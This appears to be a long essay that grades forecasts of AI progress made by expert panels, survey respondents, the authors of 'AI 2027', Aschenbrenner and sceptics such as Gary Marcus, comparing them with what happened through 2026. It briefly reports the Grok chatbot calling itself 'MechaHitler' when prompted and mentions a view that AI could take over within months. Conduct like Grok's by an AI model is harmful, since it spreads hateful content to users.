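The institute described three scenarios for 2030 to compare the panel with the company heads. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best people in most fields and does years of research in weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

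The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality, so the experts were forecasting vote shares and had not given those probabilities. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it does not, 20% will choose the rapid scenario anyway, because they read the descriptions differently. The expert's forecast of the vote share is

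0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

which is more than twice the probability. Unless the expert expects the whole panel to agree in either case, the two numbers can match only by coincidence. After readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, the institute corrected its wording. The gap between the panel and the company heads still shows up in the forecasts about jobs and working hours, but the 23% can't serve as a measure of it.

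### The 2026 timeline update

In April and May 2026 the panel again answered one of its first questions, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs from 5 (a successful brand of windscreen wiper) through 8 (electricity or the car) to 10 (an event like the rise of humans). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had expected less impact, moved about twice as far. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

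The panel also forecast when most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most members will agree before 2100 and, if they do, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

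Because of the "if", someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until about 2057. Many of the company heads' dates are more than twenty years earlier than 2057.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Between 18 August and 15 September of that year, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to do so (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The three groups gave similar answers. The table also includes Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel and explained his reasoning in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

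| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least optimistic quarter of experts | 3% or less | 10% or less | 30% or less |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Most optimistic tenth of experts | 45% or more | 65% or more | 95% or more |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

AI solved one of the problems within a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, sometimes break down under extreme conditions. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion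 late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day.

The forecast for 2027 will still probably count as good. The panel's question depends on the Clay Institute reporting a solution, and the institute's rules require a proof to appear in a qualifying outlet, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance. A proof from autumn 2026 can't meet those rules before autumn 2028. Mayland had read them, which is why he gave 2027 only 2%. If the official answer is "no", the median expert's Brier score will be 0.01. If the forecasts were scored on what AI actually did, the median expert's score would be 0.81 and Mayland's would be 0.96.

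The later dates are a better test of what people believed about AI because the two-year delay affects them less. If the Clay Institute accepts either proof by 2030, the median expert will score 0.64 on that date and Mayland 0.36. A 60% chance by 2040 means a 40% chance that AI would not manage it in 15 years, and the delay explains little of that 40%. Experts who gave low probabilities often argued that current AI could only recombine known techniques. One, a mathematician, wrote that it seemed unable to do this kind of creative work at all.

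Many of the doubters also relied on base rates. One problem solved in 25 years implies about a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030, with or without AI, which is almost exactly the experts' median. Mayland thought that rate was too high because the problems were about 100 years old on average, and one solution among seven problems of that age would imply a chance of under 5%. He still forecast 40% because he gave more weight to another consideration.

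In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a committed forecaster, said his company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Later press coverage identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, on which a team of 20 had been working for three years. Mayland called Hassabis's remark the biggest influence on his forecast. More sceptical panelists ignored or dismissed it, and one attributed it to "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute, which does not sell AI, said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

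Hassabis's timetable ended in July 2026, and a rival company solved the problem two months later. He was wrong about his own team but much closer than the Clay Institute's president or the median expert. He also had the kind of inside information that helped managers forecast their own companies' earnings. This is only one prediction, and people remember it because it nearly came true. But anyone who dismissed it because of his stake ignored useful evidence.

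### Other early results

The institute has not yet ranked LEAP's panelists by accuracy, but some results have already exceeded their forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five, about three more than the experts had expected for 2026.

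The 2026 timeline survey had a similar outcome. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

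Specialists made the same kind of error about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this no earlier than 2030, and the superforecasters also expected it later than it came. AI did it in early 2025. The date mattered because the experts thought the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI had this ability. A high test score does not show that AI can guide a novice through laboratory work, but a government that planned around the experts' date would have started its precautions at least five years late.

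The panel may have erred in the opposite direction on self-driving taxis, by overestimating their growth. The median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Waymo's 71,000 trips a day in October 2026 equaled about 0.5% of the roughly 13.6 million ride-hailing trips Americans took each day in 2024. Reaching the experts' figure would take a 14-fold increase. Mayland forecast 2.2%, because he expected regulation and manufacturing to slow their rollout however quickly the software improved.

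## People who expect transformative AI soon

The institute that runs LEAP tried to keep any one view of AI from dominating its panel, but the website AI Digest accepted forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from anyone who responded to its invitation. It found its 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter. Most expected that within about fifteen years there would be *transformative AI*, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

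Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in its analysis of the survey that the belief that transformative AI will arrive soon is fairly common in the AI safety community. Many respondents therefore probably belonged to a movement whose case for urgent action depends on fast progress, though people can hold this belief without having a stake in it.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

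Respondents forecast the best score that AI would reach on five tests by the end of the year.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
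| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

AI matched or beat the median forecast on four of the five tests, so as a group these enthusiasts did not overestimate its progress. Their biggest error was on Cybench. Some of them misjudged companies rather than AI, thinking that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The forecast for FrontierMath looks more impressive than it was because two groups' errors partly cancelled out. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

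Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be bringing in revenue of $16 billion a year by December, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

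They overestimated public concern. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. Roughly 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. OpenAI raised all three ratings that it kept. The median respondent had given a 60% chance of an increase for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Those answers have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Although respondents worried a great deal about AI in general, most underestimated how soon OpenAI would rate the danger of help with these weapons as high.

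More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on the five tests, which is close to perfect calibration, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, wrote its analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group best known for predicting very fast progress. All three organisations would gain some standing if these forecasters did well, but a sympathetic grader has little room to be generous with a test score.

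### Expecting HLMI by 2030 or later

Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five tests, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny, since individual scores on the survey's leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (*p* = 0.39).

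The survey was too noisy to show that the groups were equally good. A *p*-value of 0.39 for a gap of 0.073 implies a standard error of about 0.085 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.24, so the later group could have had a modest advantage or a small disadvantage. The five tests also largely measure the same underlying improvement in AI.

A bigger limitation is that the two groups were very similar. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. Both groups found the survey through the same website. The comparison can show whether people who expect HLMI in 2028 forecast worse than people who expect it in 2035, but it can't reveal an error that nearly all of AI Digest's readers shared, and it provides almost no evidence about people who think HLMI is a century away.

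A good score on these tests also wouldn't show that someone is right about HLMI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that HLMI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between him and forecasters with earlier dates is that he considers test scores weaker evidence of progress towards HLMI. He and those forecasters could therefore predict the same scores and still disagree by thirty years about when HLMI will arrive.

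The LEAP panel allows a rough comparison with people outside this circle. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who joined the panel in August 2025, recalls forecasting that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI Digest's respondents had already forecast 40% by the end of 2025, and they were right. They may have had a small advantage, because their survey quoted OpenAI's own figure for o3, while Epoch AI's tests scored it closer to 19%. Still, on this question the enthusiasts clearly did better than a broader group that had more time to see what AI could do.

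### Benjamin Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on reducing risks from AI. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in October 2026 he compared his own forecasts with those of other groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company heads had been a little too optimistic.

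Several of Todd's examples are hard to dispute. On a set of hard programming problems, he forecast that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and it reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they were earning $100 billion a year by July. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

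He is more lenient with the company heads. He writes that a reader would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18. A promise that took 18 months was off by a factor of three, which would matter a great deal to someone planning a new regulation or a training scheme.

Forecasters who expect AGI early don't necessarily expect more from AI than everyone else on every question. Todd's belief in short timelines did not help him forecast AI's progress in mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, lower than the median LEAP expert's 10%. The gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and coming up with new ideas turned out to be smaller than he had expected. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on employment or economic growth by now.

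### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Daniel Kokotajlo has the strongest forecasting reputation in this group. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay forecasting AI developments in each of the next five years. OpenAI hired him the following year. He left in 2024 after a public dispute and founded the AI Futures Project.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't notice the date on Kokotajlo's essay could mistake it for a slightly muddled history of the years since. Among the exceptions he listed, America restricted exports of advanced chips to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as the essay predicted, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. Both predicted dates were too late, unlike most of Kurzweil's misses. Another exception was a wave of AI propaganda that had not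 arrived, and Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

Alexander was far from neutral, since he had just helped Kokotajlo write a sequel and was introducing it to his readers. The essay tells a story rather than giving a probability for each event, so it has no Brier score. People remember it because it turned out well, and dozens of other bloggers could have written similar essays in 2021 that nobody now reads. The essay is still better evidence than most famous predictions, because Kokotajlo published the whole story in advance and readers can check the parts that failed.

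### How *AI 2027* got a score of 65%

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional American company that automates programming early in 2027 and then uses AI to speed up its research. The company has superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which companies and governments keep racing and one in which they slow down.

The authors have a cause as well as a reputation at stake. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project published proposals for controlling the pace of AI development, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee. People are more likely to listen to such proposals if the scenario seems to be coming true.

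Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of its authors, graded the predictions for 2025 themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure progress ran at less than half the predicted pace.

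Other items ran faster or slower.

| Item | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.

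The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 separate predictions equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and if all seven were exactly on pace, a mean of 75% implies that the other eight averaged 53%.

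They had a good reason to prefer the lower figure. They are much less certain about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much of it companies will buy, so the purchases are a poor measure of whether the scenario is on track. They also chose the rule that gave them the lower score and published the alternatives, whereas Kurzweil did the opposite with his supercomputer prediction.

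A formula from the group's later work turns the pace into dates. If *D* is a date in the scenario and *k* is the pace, the corresponding date in reality is

2025.25 + (*D* − 2025.25) / *k*

The 2025.25 is the start of April 2025, when the scenario came out. At a pace of 65%, the events of January 2027 would take place in late 2027 and those of December 2027 in mid-2029. At 84%, the January events would move only to spring 2027, so the choice of average changes their date by about seven months. The formula also assumes a constant pace, while the scenario describes a feedback loop that accelerates progress.

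Two other items show how much judgment the grading required. METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in their originally published graph, which contained an error. A reader who had planned around the graph could reasonably use the lower figure. The second item, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, drives the scenario's plot. It was far behind, mostly because the authors had decided that the initial speed-up was smaller than they had assumed in the scenario.

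The story's authors graded its unmeasured details more gently. They counted their prediction that AI assistants would struggle to attract many users as correct, and described coding agents as broadly in line with the story. They had also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, but they listed this only as a potential counterexample because users had partly prompted it.

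The scenario was also faster than the authors' best guess, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that guess was wrong by a third. Alexander called the scenario roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that reality would be slower. According to a note the authors added in November 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still give a 70% chance that AGI comes after it.

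This defence resembles the IEA's argument that its scenarios were not forecasts, and it has a similar weakness. *AI 2027* has the year in its title and states that its goal was predictive accuracy. Most people who heard of it probably never saw the median dates.

### The grading in August 2026

By August 2026 the same authors put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in what they counted. According to the AI Futures Project, they dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the slowest items. They also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

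*AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at that point at about $65 billion.

The authors' largest error was about public attention. They expected AI to become a much more prominent issue by then, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. They may be right, but AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern, and the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated how worried the other participants were. People who think about AI every day seem to overestimate how soon others will do the same.

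They also admitted that their account of China in mid-2026 was wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes buying computing power a national priority. There was no sign of this. Their prediction that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was much closer, as they estimated the real gap at about seven months.

### *Situational Awareness*

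Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also made both technical and political forecasts. He published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and later started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he has had both money and reputation at stake. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected the computing power used to train the best models to grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and the efficiency of the algorithms to grow at the same rate, for a combined tenfold increase each year. Public data up to mid-2025 roughly fitted those rates.

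Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, graded the essay in May 2026 and found it more convincing about computing and energy than about politics. Philipp Dubach, who publishes on his own website, was grading someone else's work, so he had less reason to be generous than the *AI 2027* team. An earlier version of his text counted eight technical predictions as confirmed and eight others as false. The successes included the predictions that models would improve by spending more computing time on each answer, and that electricity rather than chips would limit the building of American data centres. The failures included predictions of a voluntary merger of the leading AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter controls on chip exports.

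The even split depends on which claims Dubach picked from a long essay, and some of his verdicts may be premature. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, with the merger and the money from Congress as part of that. These predictions look unlikely but could still come true by then.

Verdicts on forecasts can go out of date quickly, as happened with Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI revenue would reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, the most generous estimate was $60 billion, and the forecast looked like his clearest miss. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were together earning $100 billion. If he meant a single company, he was still wrong, but by much less than it seemed in March.

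Aschenbrenner's clearest failure was his forecast that open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, would fade. He thought the leading American companies would discover methods that nobody else had, giving the United States a lasting lead if they kept those methods and their model weights secret. Instead, Chinese companies kept releasing strong open models, some with important technical innovations. In mid-2026, two of these models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were only about three to six months behind the best closed models.

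The best models are still closed, as Aschenbrenner's defenders can point out, but his policy advice depends on more than that. He wanted the government to guard AI secrets as it guards nuclear ones, which would deny rivals the technology only if they could not soon build or copy something similar. If anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, secrecy delays rivals only briefly. Some of the Chinese companies may have trained their models on the output of American ones, but that would also weaken his argument, because it would mean copying is easy.

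*AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner both forecast the technology better than they forecast how governments would react to it. Geopolitics is also among the *State of AI Report*'s worst subjects. Forecasters can extend the trend in computing power, but they have no such trend for how Congress or the Chinese government will respond to an unprecedented technology.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

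The AI Futures Project regularly publishes new timelines, so readers can check whether its forecasters respond to evidence. During 2025 they moved their dates later. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. An important reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* records their complaint that the media misreported the change. News reports had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the shift look larger than it was.

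In 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. The table gives median dates for an "automated coder", which they define as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

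They explained the first of these changes in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously estimated, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

The August update added a simple model that shows how much depends on a few guesses. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift of an automated coder and *d* is the doubling time in months, the wait is

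*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. His overall median was earlier because it also drew on other methods. Today's uplift, *u*, is very hard to measure. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, but programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part, since they might have had to work without it. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4. The formula gives spring 2029 if *u* is 1.2 and autumn 2027 if it is 4. If the doubling time, *d*, were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's other estimates would give early 2030.

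Three separate methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he found striking. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland looked at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift figures. Kokotajlo also based his doubling time partly on the opinions of Lifland and another researcher whose views are close to his own.

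### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an internal index of test scores. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October about 80% of the speedup came from AI itself.

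Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this meant for their scenario. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the rate to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but overall progress also depends on how much computing power companies buy. If software research accounts for half of overall progress, for example, it would have to run at 2.4 times its normal speed, not 1.9, to raise the overall rate to 1.7 times normal.

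Three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive of the authors' models. The authors had cut their estimate of this same effect in December 2025. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

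If METR is right, some of the world's best-known believers in fast progress were too cautious. But its figure is an estimate, and the question has not been resolved. The 80% share is a guess, METR removed important evidence from the public version of its report, and the data come from a company that benefits from appearing to make fast progress. With METR's lowest figure, 1.1, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only 1.08. Several of the authors' other methods also rely on information from Anthropic, such as its staff's estimates of their own productivity and its chart of how much research it has automated, so they do not independently confirm the result.

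The same scenario can look five months ahead on Anthropic's index but far behind on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that if reality kept pace with the scenario, AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought AI was on track for six hours. METR's tests become less reliable as tasks get longer, but a twentyfold shortfall is hard to attribute to measurement error.

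Some people who share the group's worries think it reacted too strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has long warned about the dangers of AI, so he has no obvious reason to play down the news. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that many people were making changes they should have made months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of work. The record partly supports him. All three of the group's revisions in 2026 moved its dates earlier, and as with the IEA's solar figures, a reader who had noticed the pattern in August could have guessed the direction of the next revision. But the group had moved its dates later in 2025, so its revisions had changed direction, which Musk's for self-driving cars never did.

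Paul Christiano has moved even further. According to Mowshowitz, he gave AI only an 8% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 but now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and he wants companies to pause until their safety measures improve.

Lifland and colleagues' new forecast for 2027 has a date and a fairly clear definition, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In the same article, they call for a pause. If governments or companies follow that advice, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

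## AI sceptics: Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron

People known for doubting AI are committed forecasters too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has publicly criticised neural networks since 1992 and is known for arguing that today's approach to AI is deeply flawed. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, has built a large audience by writing that the AI industry is a bubble. Both men's reputations would suffer if AI kept improving and made its owners rich. But AI could improve without enriching its owners, so a sceptic who correctly predicts poor profits may still underestimate the technology.

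### Lists of things AI could not do

In January 2020 Marcus published some simple questions that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, got wrong. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. The next model, GPT-3, answered most of them correctly. Marcus then published 15 problems that GPT-3 failed. In one, a lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers, and GPT-3 had him wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-4 solved most of the 15. In early 2025 Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of American states, and it left some out. A critic who paid $20 a month for OpenAI's newer o1 model made the same request and got all 50.

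By the third round, a reader could have guessed that the next model would solve most of the problems on the latest list, much as readers of the IEA's solar forecasts could have guessed the next revision.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replies that fixing particular examples is different from fixing a whole class of errors. Companies may train their models on questions he has published, so a later model can answer them without having learned anything general about physics or cause and effect. This is a good objection to retesting models on old questions, and the remedy is to write new ones of the same kind.

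But finding new failures is not a good test either. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet a critic that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find lots of reasoning errors within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. The critic declined because he also expected them to succeed. If a model answers 99% of such questions correctly, someone who tries 500 of them will still find about five errors. To learn whether models are improving, researchers have to measure the error rate on new questions that nobody picked for being hard. The critic also asked a five-year-old some of Marcus's earlier questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. The child will presumably learn to reason like an adult, so the errors alone did not show that GPT-3's approach was a dead end.

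At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bet about whether AI could do ten harder tasks by the end of 2027. Most people could do some of the tasks, but only exceptional people could do others. This list is a better test than the earlier ones because it has a deadline and Marcus can't replace the tasks as models improve. In early September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten. A few days later, OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians had failed to find for generations. The number of people who can do a task is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take to do it.

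### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Marcus's most famous forecast is the title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." Researchers had found *scaling laws*, regular patterns in which language models get better at predicting text as companies use more data and computing power. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that these patterns are not universal laws like gravity. He repeated his argument in Fortune (2025).

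Many people took the title of Marcus's essay to mean that progress would soon stall, but it continued. Systems based on deep learning have since won gold at the mathematical olympiad and solved famous open problems. Marcus says people misremember the essay. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and added in a 2026 post that it was not about revenue or the upper limits of AI. He had wanted researchers to build *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit rules and logic of older programs. He now considers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, neurosymbolic because it uses tools such as a code interpreter.

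Marcus has a point, since companies got from GPT-3 to today's systems partly by training models on problems with checkable answers and giving them tools, as well as by making them bigger. But a language model still determines what code Claude Code writes and what it does when the code fails. If adding a code interpreter makes a language model neurosymbolic, nearly every successful AI agent supports his view, and it is hard to say what would have counted against it. In any case, a minister who planned for slow progress after reading the essay in 2022 would have been badly unprepared. Marcus has conceded that he did not anticipate how well Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work.

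He made a clearer forecast in December 2024, when he wrote that he would bet a lot on returns from language models diminishing "now or very soon". He had often speculated that progress might slow for five years. Two years later there is little sign of this, and METR's estimate for Anthropic's models suggests progress has sped up.

Yet Marcus has never argued that AGI is impossible or that AI is safe. In the same article he wrote that AGI will come, though not soon, and that even a 5% chance of being wrong about diminishing returns would justify preparing immediately. He wants a global treaty, which he thinks could take a decade to negotiate.

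### Marcus's yearly predictions

In March 2024 Marcus made seven predictions for the year. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat about OpenAI's o3 model. He also asked a critic to review them, and the critic scored each one from 0 to 1.

| Prediction for 2024 | Critic's score |
|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
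| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little "moat", or lasting advantage over rivals | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (facts that AI makes up) | 1 |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | 0 |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.25 out of 7 |

The critic thought a case could be made for 4 or even 5. The biggest dispute was over the "massive advance". The critic pointed to o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering and which OpenAI announced in 2024. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when almost everyone expected it soon. He is largely right about that. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at 76%, but it came out in August 2025. If Marcus had been 80% sure that it would not come out in time, his Brier score would have been 0.04, compared with 0.58 for the market. But someone who relied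 on "no massive advance" would have missed reasoning models, the most important development of the year.

Marcus and the critic also disagreed about adoption, because Marcus had not said how much adoption would count as "modest". The critic saw companies everywhere rushing to add AI to their products, and Marcus answered that trying something out is not the same as adopting it.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus admitted several mistakes. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion, and he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He also acknowledged that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared and that he had overestimated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024.

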